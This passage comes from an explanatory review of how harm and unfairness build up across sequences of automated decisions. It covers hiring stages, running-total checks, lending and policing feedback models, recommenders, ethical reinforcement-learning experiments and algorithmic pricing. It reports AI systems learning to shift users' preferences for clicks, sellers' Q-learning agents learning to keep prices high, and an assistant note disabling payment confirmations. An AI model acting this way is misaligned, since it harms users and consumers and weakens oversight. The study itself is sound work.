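Stewart disclaims formal results, describing the conditions as heuristics and the predicates C and V as "conceptual placeholders", so ethical non-closure is a definition with illustrations, not a theorem about AI agents. How often real agents produce such trajectories is an empirical question.

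### A hiring process in three stages

In the hiring example, an employer screens CVs, tests skills and scores interviews. A rule requires the selection rate for a protected group to be at least 80% of the rate for the majority, and the employer applies it to each stage separately. With 1,000 applicants from each group, the process runs as follows.

| Stage | Majority pass rate | Protected group pass rate | Ratio | Majority applicants left | Protected applicants left |
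|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV screening | 90% | 72% | 0.8 | 900 | 720 |
| Skills test | 80% | 64% | 0.8 | 720 | 461 |
| Interview | 64% | 51.2% | 0.8 | 461 | 236 |

Each stage passes. But each rate applies only to the people who got through the stage before, so the rates multiply:

(0.72 × 0.64 × 0.512) / (0.90 × 0.80 × 0.64) = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

Protected applicants get the job at about half the majority's rate. (Stewart rounds the last pass rate to 51%, which would put the interview stage slightly below 0.8.) For any threshold θ between 0 and 1, the overall ratio can fall below θ even when every stage meets it, because θⁿ is smaller than θ when the number of stages, n, is two or more.

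This part of the argument proves only that a minimum ratio at each stage does not guarantee the same minimum overall. A stricter minimum at each stage can guarantee it. If every stage must reach 0.93, the overall ratio after three stages is at least 0.93³, or about 0.804. Stewart writes that the thesis would need revision if checks on actions could provably bound the disparity of a trajectory, and they can when the number of stages is known. However, the stricter minimum requires the employer to reject some processes whose overall ratio is acceptable. If CV screening has a ratio of 0.85 and the other two stages treat the groups equally, the overall ratio is 0.85, but the screening fails the stricter test. Keeping the overall ratio at about 0.8 also requires a higher minimum as the number of stages grows, reaching about 0.98 for ten. If an agent may take any number of steps, no fixed minimum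 below 1 at each step can guarantee an overall minimum.

Whether closure fails depends on how the effects of actions combine. Sums break it, since many small exposures can together exceed a limit that each one respects. Closure holds for maximums, although Stewart lists both rules among those that break it. If no single action causes more than 5 units of harm, the worst action in the trajectory causes no more than 5 either. Stateless checks can therefore enforce a requirement that concerns only the worst single action.

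The 80% figure comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. The Guidelines avoid the mistake in the example because an assessment begins with the "bottom line", the selection rates for the total process, according to the EEOC (2024), the agency that enforces US law against job discrimination. If these rates show an adverse impact on a group, the employer should then evaluate the components. An overall ratio of 0.512 would count as evidence of adverse impact at the first step.

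An investigator who then examined the components would find each one exactly at four-fifths, where the rule creates no presumption either way. But under the Guidelines, a smaller difference can still amount to adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. With 1,000 applicants from each group, a gap between 90% and 72% is far too large to be due to chance.

Checking only the overall ratio can also miss a problem at one stage if another stage offsets it. Suppose a skills test has a ratio of 0.7 and a later interview has a ratio of 1.2. The overall ratio is 0.84, and under the Guidelines the agencies would not usually expect the employer to examine the test. They made exceptions, for example where courts had generally found a requirement such as a minimum height unrelated to the job. Employee representatives objected to the bottom-line approach at the time, according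 to the Federal Register (1978). An interview that favours other members of the same group does not help a person whom the test wrongly excluded. Checks on individual stages therefore remain useful even when the whole trajectory is assessed.

The EEOC approved a final rule rescinding the Guidelines in December 2026, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's plan did not affect other agencies' use of the Guidelines.

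### Adding a running total

The employer could have caught the problem before the last interview with a decision-by-decision check that tracks the overall ratio. Before each stage, the employer multiplies the overall ratio so far by the ratio expected at the next stage, and goes ahead only if the result is at least 0.8. After the CV screening the overall ratio is already 0.8, so a skills test with an expected ratio of 0.8 would fail the check because it would bring the overall ratio down to 0.64.

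The same method answers much of the case against such checks. Let H be the harm an agent has done so far, h(a) the harm that action a would add, and B the violation budget. The check is:

allow action a only if H + h(a) ≤ B

The total starts at zero and no permitted action can take it above B, so it stays within the budget however long the trajectory runs. Nobody has to review the whole trajectory. In the painkiller example, with a budget of one month's supply per patient, the check allows the first request and stops the second.

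This approach also works when harm depends on the order or combination of actions. An evaluator can define h(a) as the harm of the history with a minus the harm of the history without it. In the example of the two recommendations, item B then adds no harm when it comes first and the full harm when it follows A. These increments always add up to the harm of the whole trajectory. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, use this method in training. At each step, the agent's reward is the change in the episode's score so far, so the rewards sum to the complete episode's score. They also add the running totals to the agent's observations, because the best next action depends on how much of the budget is left.

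The record of an agent's past actions need not be long. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes ordinary access control as a check that typically depends on the agent's identity and the type of action it proposes, but not on its earlier actions. An agent with permission to read a database and to send email can therefore read confidential data and email it out. The paper's alternative also uses the agent's path so far, but most rules need only a few values from that path, such as the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps taken. Software can update these values after each step with little computation. Some rules also need a record that covers several agents, since two agents can jointly break a rule while each stays within its permissions.

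### Adding foresight

A running total is no use against an action whose harm comes later. When an assistant saves a note telling itself not to ask for confirmation before payments, the note itself harms nobody, so h(a) is zero. The standard remedy in reinforcement learning is an action-value function, Q(s, a), which gives the total to expect from taking action a in state s and then following the agent's policy. With harm in place of reward, it is

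Q(s, a) = h(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s, a, s′) · V(s′)

Here h(s, a) is the immediate harm, T is the transition function, and V(s′) is the expected harm from the next state onwards. Suppose the assistant will make 200 more payments, and the note raises the chance of a wrong payment from 0.1% to 1% each time. Without discounting, the expected number of wrong payments is 2 if the assistant saves the note and 0.2 if it does not. A check that blocked any action with an expected total above 0.5 would block the note when the assistant tried to save it. This expresses the consequentialist answer to the puzzle about permissible acts mathematically.

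Running totals and foresight need each other. Suppose a clinic's assistant can renew a four-week course of medicine. Each week causes 1 unit of side effects, stopping early causes 6 units, and the patient's remaining budget is 3. A running total allows the first three weeks. In the fourth week the assistant can continue and reach 4 units, or stop and reach 9, and both exceed the budget. The mistake was to start. A better check is:

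allow action a only if (harm so far) + (harm of a) + (least further harm the agent can still guarantee) ≤ B

At the start of the course this comes to 0 + 1 + 3 = 4, so the check blocks it. If the condition holds at the start, the agent always has at least one permitted action, the one that leads to the least further harm, and the total never exceeds the budget. An evaluator who knew all three quantities could therefore prevent every violation of this kind while judging one decision at a time.

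On this argument, the checks that fail are those that ignore the past or consider only the immediate result. Stewart partly accepts this, writes that a check on radicalising recommendations would need to be "trajectory-aware", and treats moderation that considers a user's history as an early form of trajectory-level governance. The substantive disagreement is about whether anyone can build such a check for a given agent, and whether an outside auditor could apply it. Whether to call the check "action-level" is mostly a matter of terminology.

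### What these checks require

To calculate Q, a developer has to know how actions change the world. An agent without that knowledge has to learn by trial and error, and may cause serious harm while finding out which actions are harmful. Exact calculation also becomes impractical as the number of states grows. An appointment book with 40 slots, each free or taken, has about a trillion possible states, even without recording which patient has each slot. Developers can simplify the model or estimate the values, but then the check is only as accurate as the resulting estimate.

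Learning agents add a further difficulty. Q describes what happens if the agent follows a particular policy after the present action, so the old values no longer apply when the policy changes. If a coding model gets new parameters every five hours, its developer would have to re-estimate the Q values just as often.

Even a check that covers all future steps can give almost no weight to late harm if its discount factor γ is below 1. Nashed and colleagues note that such a factor keeps the value finite when a process has no end. But with γ = 0.99, harm 500 steps ahead counts for less than 1% of its actual size. If the process has a fixed end, a developer can avoid this problem by setting γ to 1.

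The check also needs access to the relevant state. One medical practice's records miss painkillers that the patient obtains from another. In models of partially observable processes, the agent works with probabilities for the states it might be in, which makes the calculation even harder. Stewart's main reply to technical solutions is that an auditor may have no access to the agent's states, transition probabilities or reward function. Stewart compares the auditor to an accountant who can't recompute a bank's internal risk models from its published balance sheet. If three companies supply the three hiring stages, the interview company may not know the ratio from the CV screening, so nobody can keep the running ratio. This argument is a strong reply to the claim that regulators can rely on such checks today. It doesn't rule out their use by a developer with full access, and a regulator could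 require the developer to share the running totals.

Measurement is the hardest requirement to meet for some harms. Tablets, payments and messages are easy to count before an action goes ahead, but nobody has a comparable figure for how much one sympathetic reply adds to a user's isolation. Stewart also points out that some harm may emerge only after hundreds of interactions, beyond the assessment period. Small errors matter more here than in single-decision evaluation because they accumulate in the running total. If the estimate for each action is too low by 0.01 units, the total after 1,000 actions is too low by 10, so the true total could exceed a budget of 5 while the estimate stays below it.

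The objection therefore holds for some systems but not others. A pharmacy with one complete record and a known dose limit can rely on checks at each prescription. The developer of a companion app has no agreed measure of the harm, limited knowledge of how the app's replies change people, and no information about the rest of their lives. The developer would have to study outcomes over time before a check could add up the harm.

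### Budgets met on average and in each episode

When developers can count violations, they still have to decide what the budget applies to. The usual formal tool is a constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost to the four parts of the ordinary model. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost is within the budget:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ B

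E is the average over episodes, R is an episode's reward and C is its cost, such as the number of violations. A common way to solve the problem is to penalize the agent by an amount, λ, for each violation. Singh and colleagues describe a version in which the training program compares the recent average cost with the budget after each update. It raises λ if the average is above the budget and lowers λ if the average is below it.

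A constraint on average violations allows episodes with few violations to offset episodes with many. For example, two agents might each earn 10 points in every episode, with a limit of one violation per episode on average. One agent commits exactly one violation every time, while the other commits none in nine episodes and ten in the tenth. Both average one violation per episode, so both satisfy the constraint.

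Let G be the pair of totals for an episode (points and violations), and let u be a rule that scores the pair. Suppose u gives full credit for the points if there is at most one violation and no credit otherwise. A developer can average the totals over episodes and then score the result, which is u(E[G]), or score each episode and then average the scores, which is E[u(G)].

| Agent | Violations in ten episodes | Average violations | u(E[G]) | E[u(G)] |
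|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 in every episode | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Uneven | 0 in nine, 10 in one | 1 | 10 | 9 |

Averaging first gives both agents 10. Scoring first gives the uneven agent nothing for its bad episode, so its average falls to 9.

The order makes no difference if u is linear, as it is when the developer subtracts a fixed amount per violation. With a penalty of 2 points per violation, the steady agent scores 8 in every episode. The uneven agent scores 10 nine times and −10 once, which also averages 8. Raising the penalty lowers both averages equally, so no fixed penalty per violation can distinguish the two agents. In experiments with the survival game Craftax, Singh and colleagues found that training methods with similar average results differed in their worst episodes.

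An average budget does give some protection. If violations average one per episode, then at most one episode in ten can have ten or more, since otherwise those episodes alone would push the average above one. The uneven agent is exactly at that limit. The same caution applies to the risk budget that Kaptein and colleagues propose, which caps the expected number of tasks that end in a violation across all of an organisation's agents. The organisation could meet it even if a single agent caused nearly all the violations.

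Scoring each episode separately does not guarantee that every episode stays within the budget either. If the uneven agent earned 12 points per episode instead of 10, its average score would be 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, and a developer who maximised E[u(G)] would prefer it to the steady agent. A developer who wants no episode to exceed the budget has to impose that as a separate requirement, or make the penalty for a breach large enough to outweigh any gain. Singh and colleagues cite an existing method, Sauté RL, that aims at such a hard cap by keeping a running total during training, in the form of the remaining budget, which it includes in the agent's state.

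Singh and colleagues accept average budgets in some cases. For electricity use or network bandwidth, a saving in one episode makes up for an excess in another. An injury to one patient is different, because treating the next nine carefully doesn't repair it.

How the developer defines an episode then matters as much as which formula they choose. If an episode is one booking or one prescription request, the count resets to zero each time, so the patient who asks for painkillers three times in a month stays within the budget in all three episodes. To protect that patient, the developer has to define the episode as everything the assistant does for one person over the month, and keep a record for that long.

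## Models and simulations of decisions that change the people they affect

Checking the future effects of decisions requires a transition function, and nobody knows that function for borrowers, patients or residents of a policed district. Researchers have therefore assumed simple versions of it and worked out the consequences. Much of this work builds on a one-step model of bank lending.

### How a fairness rule can lower credit scores

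Researchers in algorithmic fairness used to test decision rules mostly on a population at a single point in time. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) examines what happens to borrowers after a lending decision. In its model, a bank lends to everyone whose credit score is above a threshold, which may differ between two groups. Borrowers who repay gain points, those who default lose points, and people who are refused a loan keep the score they had. A rule counts as harming a group if it lowers the group's average score.

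In their experiments with credit-score data, Liu and colleagues set the gain from repayment at 75 points and the loss from default at 150. A borrower who repays with probability p can then expect a change of

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

A loan therefore raises borrowers' scores on average only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what it earns from a repaid loan, the bank makes money on average only when that chance is above 80%. Loans with a chance between two thirds and 80% lose the bank money but raise borrowers' scores on average, while loans with a chance below two thirds lose money and lower scores.

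Suppose a group has 100 applicants. The best 20 each have a 90% chance of repaying, the next 20 have 70%, the next 20 have 30%, and the rest have lower chances.

| Share of the group that gets a loan | Repayment chance of the last 20 added | Average change for those 20 | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +52.5 | +10.5 |
| 40% | 70% | +7.5 | +12.0 |
| 60% | 30% | −82.5 | −4.5 |

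A bank that cared only about profit would lend to the first 20. Suppose the bank also serves a second group of 900 applicants, of whom 540 have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest 30%. Demographic parity, a rule meant to protect the small group, requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group. The most profitable common share is 60%, because refusing good customers in the large group would cost more than the bad loans in the small one. As a result, the small group's average score falls by 4.5 points, when it would have risen by 10.5 without the rule.

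Liu and colleagues proved that demographic parity and equality of opportunity can each raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. Equality of opportunity requires the bank to lend to the same share of those who would repay in each group. A bank that only maximises profit cannot lower the average, provided that every loan it expects to profit from is also expected to raise the borrower's score.

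"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" applied its model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times the profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equality of opportunity and simple profit maximization did not. When a default cost ten times the profit, none of the three lowered it, because the bank was more cautious and lent to few people who were likely to default. The scores and repayment rates came from real records, but the paper assumed that repaying a loan raised a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowered it by 150.

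The comparison can reverse if the bank underestimates how often a disadvantaged group repays, because it then lends that group too little and a fairness rule has more room to help. Liu and colleagues also suggested maximising the group's average score directly, within a limit on lost profit. In the example, the bank would lend to 40% of the small group and give up its profit from that group. To find that lending rate, it would need an accurate model of how loans affect borrowers.

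### Testing a rule on the population it creates

In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues formulated this problem in general terms and called it performative prediction. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) adapts their framework to lending. Each decision rule θ produces its own population, D(θ), which nobody can observe until the rule is in use. Developers usually measure a rule's errors on the population that existed beforehand, but its later errors depend on D(θ).

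A small example shows how misleading an accuracy check can become. Suppose the medical practice's assistant reserves urgent appointments according to a weekly forecast, and patients describe more requests as urgent when more of these appointments are available:

urgent requests = 10 + 0.5 × forecast

Suppose an assistant forecasts weekly appointment requests. Ten requests would arrive without a forecast, and each appointment in the forecast draws another half a request. A forecast of 10 therefore brings 15 requests. If the developer retrains the assistant on each week's requests, the next forecast of 15 brings 17.5, and the numbers settle at 20. From then on the forecast is exactly right every week, although half the requests exist only because of it. If each extra appointment in the forecast drew one or more extra requests, the numbers would never settle.

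D'Amour and colleagues (2020) used simulations to track fairness over time. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) cites this work as showing that static analysis misses long-term problems. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) similarly conclude from D'Amour's work and Liu's that a rule can be fair in every round and still produce unfairness in the long run. In lending, for example, a default lowers the borrower's score, which the same rule will use next time. Later researchers responded by training policies on the whole sequence of decisions, with a limit on the gap between groups over time.

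### Records that depend on earlier decisions

In predictive policing, where the police go affects which crimes they record. Ensign and colleagues studied this in 2018 using urn processes, a standard tool of probability theory. In a simple version, an urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by district. Each day the police draw a ball at random, return it, and patrol the district of that colour. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

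If two districts have equal crime but the record starts with a 60 to 40 split, the expected share of patrols in the first district stays at 60% indefinitely. New entries never correct the imbalance because each district adds them in proportion to its patrols.

If one district has more crime than the other, its share of patrols tends towards 100%. If it has twice as much crime and both districts start with 50 entries, it has roughly 5,000 entries by the time the other has 500. It then receives 91% of patrols with two thirds of the crime. Smaller differences in crime take far longer to affect patrols substantially. If one district had only 10% more crime, the other's record would have to grow from 50 entries to about 51,000 before the first received twice as many patrols. A proof of the long-run outcome therefore doesn't show what a city would see in ten years.

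According to She and colleagues, Ensign's model ends with police going only to the neighbourhoods with the most recorded incidents, and deliberately sending some patrols elsewhere reduces the bias. Statisticians can also correct the record by dividing each crime that patrols find by the chance that a patrol was there to find it, so a crime found in a district that gets 10% of patrols counts as ten. This correction doesn't work for a district that gets no patrols.

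She and colleagues built their own policing simulation with invented crimes. Each day, a model picked the 50 map cells with the highest predicted crime, and police found a larger share of the incidents near those cells than elsewhere. Over 105 combinations of settings, the average measure of unequal allocation between districts rose from 0.7% to 21.5%. The share of crimes that police discovered away from the chosen cells accounted for 69% of the variation between settings, and raising it reduced the inequality. In a real city, the strength of the feedback loop would depend heavily on how much the police learn by other means, such as calls from residents.

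Lenders' records are similarly incomplete, because lenders learn whether someone repays only if they make the loan. Valdrighi and colleagues show that a lender who measures fairness only among accepted applicants can miss a large disparity. Measured this way, equality of opportunity cannot reveal any disparity, because it compares the shares of creditworthy applicants in each group who got loans, and among people who got loans that share is 100% in every group.

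The lender can fill the gap by predicting whether rejected applicants would have repaid, but the predictions bring in their own bias. If r is a group's rejection rate and ε is the average overestimate for its rejected applicants, the measured gap in ability to repay between groups 1 and 0 is

measured gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀)

Suppose group 1's true repayment rate is 6 percentage points lower than group 0's, the lender rejects 60% of group 1, and its model overestimates repayment among those rejected applicants by 10 points. This raises group 1's measured repayment rate by 6 points, so if the model has no error for group 0, the measured gap is zero.

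Valdrighi and colleagues' training method, SELLF, gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble rejected ones, and penalises the policy if the two sets become too different. In a simulated lending market, SELLF reduced the true gap in equality of opportunity to 0.03, compared with 0.30 to 0.41 for four existing methods that had access only to accepted applicants' outcomes. However, the lender earned about 60% less profit with SELLF than with those methods. In a simulation of school admissions, the smallest gap any method achieved was 0.12, above the target of 0.05.

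The theory behind the method requires every kind of applicant the lender might reject to have had some chance of acceptance. The lender therefore has to make some loans it expects to fail, which harm borrowers as well as the lender. On Liu's figures, a borrower with a 30% chance of repaying loses 82.5 credit score points on average. Using loans to measure unfairness can therefore cause the harm being studied, unless the lender protects these borrowers.

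### Recommenders that change preferences

A recommender can change what people want as well as what they have. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe users, creators and the recommender as one connected system. They write the change in a user as

x(t+1) = f(x(t), y(t))

where x is the user's internal state, including preferences, and y is what the recommender shows. The user's clicks then become data for the next round of training.

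Whether a recommender changes its users' tastes can depend on how far ahead it plans. Suppose a user always clicks on half of the news items shown. The same user clicks on only 30% of celebrity items at first, but each one shown raises that rate by a tenth of its remaining distance to 100%. A recommender that maximises the next click always shows news and gets about 50 clicks per 100 items. One that plans over all 100 items shows only celebrity stories and gets about 93. Rewarding clicks can therefore favour changing the user's taste even if the designers did not intend it.

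De Pasquale and colleagues consider recommenders based on reinforcement learning largely experimental and little used in production. But a short-sighted system can also change preferences. If exposure increases interest in every topic at the rate above, such a system will show only news to a user who starts at 51% for news and 50% for sport. After ten items, that user clicks on news 83% of the time, and the training data seem to show a strong preference that began as a difference of one percentage point.

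Both examples assume that exposure increases interest. If people got bored instead, the short-sighted recommender would switch to sport after the first item or two and keep alternating. Only evidence from real users can show which assumption holds for which people.

A related loop involves prediction accuracy. De Pasquale and colleagues note that some groups of users get less relevant recommendations because the system models them less accurately, and these users then engage less. Better prediction would not remove every disparity, because attention concentrates at the top of a ranked list. A tiny difference in predicted interest can therefore mean a large difference in how many people see a creator's work.

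### When a fairer rule also pays

In Liu's one-step model, the bank's profit and the fairness rule seem to conflict. Two papers from 2026 find that this conflict can shrink or disappear when the lender meets the same people again.

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, require the gap between two groups' average scores to stay within a limit. They define the price of fairness as the share of profit a lender gives up to meet that limit, in the worst case:

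price of fairness = 1 − (best profit within the limit) / (best profit without it)

In a single round, the price approaches 100% as the limit approaches zero, even if the two groups start with almost identical scores. Over many rounds, a lender can do much better by lending to people whose loans lose money at first but raise their scores on average. In Liu's example, these are the applicants whose chance of repaying is between two thirds and 80%.

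This is because the bank loses money only on the early loans and profits from the later ones. Suppose a borrower costs the bank half a unit on each of the first five loans, where a unit is the profit on one repaid loan, and then repays reliably. Over 100 loans, the bank loses 2.5 units and earns 95.

But the proof depends on strong assumptions. In the version where scores change after every loan, almost everyone the lender selects must repay, and each success must cut the remaining chance of failure by at least two thirds. A 70% chance of repaying is far too low to qualify. A second version relaxes these conditions but assumes the lender observes many loans to each person before updating the score. In a simulation with a million invented people and 100 rounds, the investment policy produced a smaller gap and more total profit than three alternatives, although the simulated repayment chances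 did not meet all the assumptions. The lender never selects people whose scores a loan would be expected to lower, so the proofs apply only if the permitted gap is wide enough to allow for these people.

In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi and colleagues ask when a fairer rule would lower the lender's own costs after just one round. The answer turns on applicants at the lender's break-even point. Suppose a default costs five times the profit on a repaid loan, which puts that point at a repayment chance of five sixths. A loan to such a person earns nothing on average. But suppose that repaying it raises the person's chance of repaying the next loan to 90%. That next loan is worth

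0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 units

If the person defaults instead, the lender refuses the next application and loses nothing more. The first loan therefore brings an expected later profit of 5/6 × 0.4, or about 0.33 units. A lender that ignores later loans turns down people just below the break-even point and misses this profit.

The lender can end its involvement after a default, but the borrower keeps the lower credit score. This matters less near the lender's break-even point. If repayment raises the score by 75 points and default lowers it by 150, a borrower with a five-in-six chance of repaying still gains 37.5 points on average. Their interests conflict again when the lender approves borrowers who are much less likely to repay.

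Valdrighi and colleagues simulated 500,000 applicants using the same kind of credit data as Liu. They varied the weight on fairness from 0 to 1, and measured fairness by the refusal rate of whichever group was refused more often, with a lower rate counting as fairer. With Liu's figures for repayment and default, for every weight below about 0.19, some higher weight did at least as well on both fairness and the lender's later costs, and better on one of them. At a weight of about 0.19, the score threshold for Black applicants had fallen from about 655 to 580, while the threshold for white applicants had not changed.

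Defining fairness as equal refusal rates gave the opposite result. To equalise the rates, the lender lent to more Black applicants but also turned away more white applicants, who were the large majority. The profit lost on white applicants outweighed the gain from the extra loans to Black applicants, and the lender's later costs were lowest when it gave fairness no weight.

A further experiment by Valdrighi and colleagues shows that accuracy can mislead anyone who monitors such a system. They assumed that scores fell by 150 points after each default and never rose, and they judged the lender by its accuracy. When the lender approved more Black applicants, many of them defaulted and their scores dropped. The lender's later refusals then counted as correct decisions, so its accuracy rose in the next round even though those applicants had become less creditworthy. This apparent improvement disappeared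 when the researchers judged the lender by its profits and losses on loans instead.

### Why the results differ

These models disagree partly because their authors made different assumptions and measured different things.

| Model | Length | Effect of a refusal on the score | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | One round | None | Group's average score |
| She and colleagues | Many rounds | Random change | Largest rise in the gap in lending rates |
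| Valdrighi and colleagues, selective labels | 10,000 decisions | None | Gap in lending to people who would repay |
| Jabbari and Wang | 100 rounds | None | Gap in average scores, and total profit |
| Valdrighi and colleagues, delayed cost | One round | −50 points | Refusal rates, and lender's later costs |

Whether a person benefits from a loan in these models depends partly on the assumed effect of a refusal. Liu and colleagues set that effect to zero because they thought a refusal does little damage compared with a default. In the simulations of profit-based lending in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi and colleagues subtracted 50 points for a refusal. If p is the chance of repayment, a loan changes a person's score by 225p − 150 points on average. This is better than losing 50 points if p is above 44%, but better than no change only if p is above 67%. A loan to someone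 with a 55% chance of repaying therefore leaves them worse off than a refusal in the first model and better off in the second.

The choice of measure can matter just as much. In simulations of 768 versions of a lending system, She and colleagues found that a profit-maximising lender was fairer in the long run than one that followed equality of opportunity. They considered this consistent with Liu's results, but in Liu's credit-score experiments equality of opportunity did not lower the Black group's average score. The fairness measure used by She and colleagues was how far the gap in lending rates rose above its starting level. On that measure, a lender whose gap goes from 30 points to 31 does better than one whose gap goes from 2 to 8, although the first lender's gap is always much larger. Some of the profit-maximising lender's advantage may therefore come from starting with a wide gap.

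Simulation cannot show which measure is right. Schwöbel and Remmers (2022), in *The Long Arc of Fairness*, argue that decision-makers should first state their long-term ethical goal, then choose a measure for it and model the effects of each option. For example, a bank that lends only to the wealthy may predict repayment very accurately and still deny people from poorer families any chance to invest, and whether that counts as a failure depends on the goal.

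Given a goal and a measure, a simulation can show that a harmful feedback loop is possible under stated assumptions, and which assumptions matter most. She and colleagues also modelled a system that scores patients' risk of opioid addiction. In their account, patients with high scores may receive too little medicine and visit more doctors, which raises their scores again. The average gap between men's and women's scores grew from 0.25% to 2.86%, and the choice between two types of prediction model accounted for 97% of the variation between settings. A developer could act on that finding without knowing exactly how patients respond, but it holds only for the range of responses the researchers tried.

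She and her colleagues did not check their simulations against real outcomes, so the results do not establish how large these effects are in the world. They point out that such a check would require running a lending or policing system under every setting, which would be extremely difficult and ethically questionable. Instead, they compared their results with earlier models. Because they had taken their assumptions about borrowers and policing largely from the same literature, the agreement is weak evidence about real borrowers or cities. They suggest that developers compare a simulation with data collected after release and update it where the two disagree. A lender could begin with the effect of a refusal, by following the later credit scores of applicants just above and just below its threshold.

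## Controlled experiments with learning agents

In the lending and policing models, researchers mostly chose the decision rule and assumed how people would respond to it. In experiments with learning agents, they choose the rewards and the environment, then measure the policy an agent learns. These experiments can show whether ordinary training produces a harmful pattern that nobody asked for. They are weaker evidence about the size of the harm in practice, because the people in them are usually simulated.

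### Violation budgets in a survival game

Singh and colleagues tested whether it matters in practice if a violation budget applies on average or to each episode. They used Craftax, a game in which an agent gathers food and materials, makes tools and fights off creatures. They added three ethical rules, each against something that can earn points. The first forbids killing harmless creatures such as cows. The second counts each unit of wood gathered beyond eight in an episode as a violation. The third forbids killing hostile creatures more than five tiles away.

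The researchers compared four training methods in 183 runs of a billion game steps each. The first method subtracted ten points for each violation and, in some versions, ended the episode after one or several violations. The second also used a fixed penalty but varied its weight. The third adjusted the penalty to keep average violations within a budget. The fourth scored each episode separately and gave almost no credit for points once the episode was over budget. They then switched off all penalties and counted every violation in about 2,400 episodes per setting.

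The four methods had the same trade-off between average score and average violations. An agent with no ethical training scored about 37 points and killed a harmless creature in 95% of episodes. Bringing such killings close to zero lowered the score by five or six points with every method. Singh and colleagues found differences when they compared agents with similar scores episode by episode.

| Training | Average score | Episodes with any killing | Episodes with more than one | Average killings in worst tenth of episodes |
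|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of one in each episode | 34.2 | 56% | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Budget of 0.5 on average | 34.3 | 48% | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed low penalty | 35.3 | 76% | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The agent with the fixed low penalty committed 3.0 violations per thousand steps, compared with 1.7 and 1.6 for the other two, so its average alone would have shown that it was riskier, and the 13.8% is not very surprising. It is fairer to compare the agents with the average budget and the per-episode budget, because their averages nearly match. Both rarely went over budget, but the agent with the average budget did so about three times as often. The agent with the per-episode budget killed something in more episodes, so it is the better choice only if one killing is tolerable and a second is much worse.

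The gap was wider for the wood rule. At about 34.5 points, the agent with the per-episode budget committed more than one violation in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the agent with an average budget. Their worst tenth of episodes averaged 1.14 and 3.73 violations, respectively. The 10% and 1.14 figures can both be right only if the runs differed widely, because if a tenth of the episodes in every run had at least two violations, the worst tenth would average at least two. Singh and colleagues report that one run collapsed.

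The agents trained on separate episodes could also observe their running totals of points and violations, which may have given them an advantage. To check this, the researchers gave the same totals to agents with a fixed penalty. The worst tenth of episodes then averaged 1.12 killings at a score of 32.5, compared with 1.18 at 32.9 without the totals. The totals alone therefore made little difference, although neither score matches the 34.2 in the main comparison.

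All the results come from one game, with three runs per setting. The rule about distant creatures provided almost no test of the agents, since even those without ethical training broke it only about once in 70,000 steps.

A reviewer could recognise any killing from a single action, but would need the history to know whether it was the first or second. With wood, the reviewer could not even recognise a violation from a single action, because cutting the ninth unit looks exactly like cutting the eighth.

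*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces 98 small grid worlds in which rules conflict with one another, unlike those in Craftax. Most are variations on the trolley problem, where an agent on its way to a goal can pull levers or push bystanders to change whom a runaway trolley hits. Designers rank the moral norms in a "morality chain" and weight them so that a small improvement on a higher norm outweighs everything below it. In one example, avoiding personal harm has a weight of 200 and minimising deaths a weight of 1.

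In a scenario called Switch7, an agent rewarded only for its task scored 0.042 out of 1. A method designed to respect constraints scored 0.470, and an agent with moral costs subtracted from its reward scored 0.786. High scores can be misleading, however, because random actions scored 0.955 in one scenario involving self-sacrifice, better than both constraint-based methods tested.

MoralityGym tests sequences of actions because a step towards the goal looks harmless unless a reviewer knows that a trolley is coming and that the agent has just passed the lever. However, it is not well suited to measuring how harm builds up. Its training signal penalizes breaking a norm such as "do not push" only the first time in each episode, although other norms count the total number of people harmed. Its final score averages over episodes, so it can fail to reveal the uneven agents that Singh and colleagues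 were looking for.

### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

Pricing experiments involve several learning agents, each of which affects what the others learn. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two sellers that set prices at the same time, over and over again. Each used Q-learning, a method that estimates the action values Q(s, a) by trial and error and keeps them in a table. The state was the two sellers' previous prices, the action was the next price, and the reward was profit. With 15 possible prices, there were 225 states and 3,375 entries in each seller's table. After each period, a seller updated one entry:

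new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · [profit + δ · best Q(s′, a′)]

The learning rate α sets how much new experience changes the estimate, and δ is the discount factor. The sellers sometimes tried random prices, but less often over time.

The two sellers could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. Each unit cost 1 to supply. The competitive price, at which neither seller could earn more in a single period by changing its price alone, was about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both sellers would have charged about 1.93. Calvano and colleagues found that prices usually settled somewhat below the monopoly level but well above the competitive one. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reports a replication with 1,024 pairs of sellers, in which the average price was about 1.78, a fifth above the competitive level.

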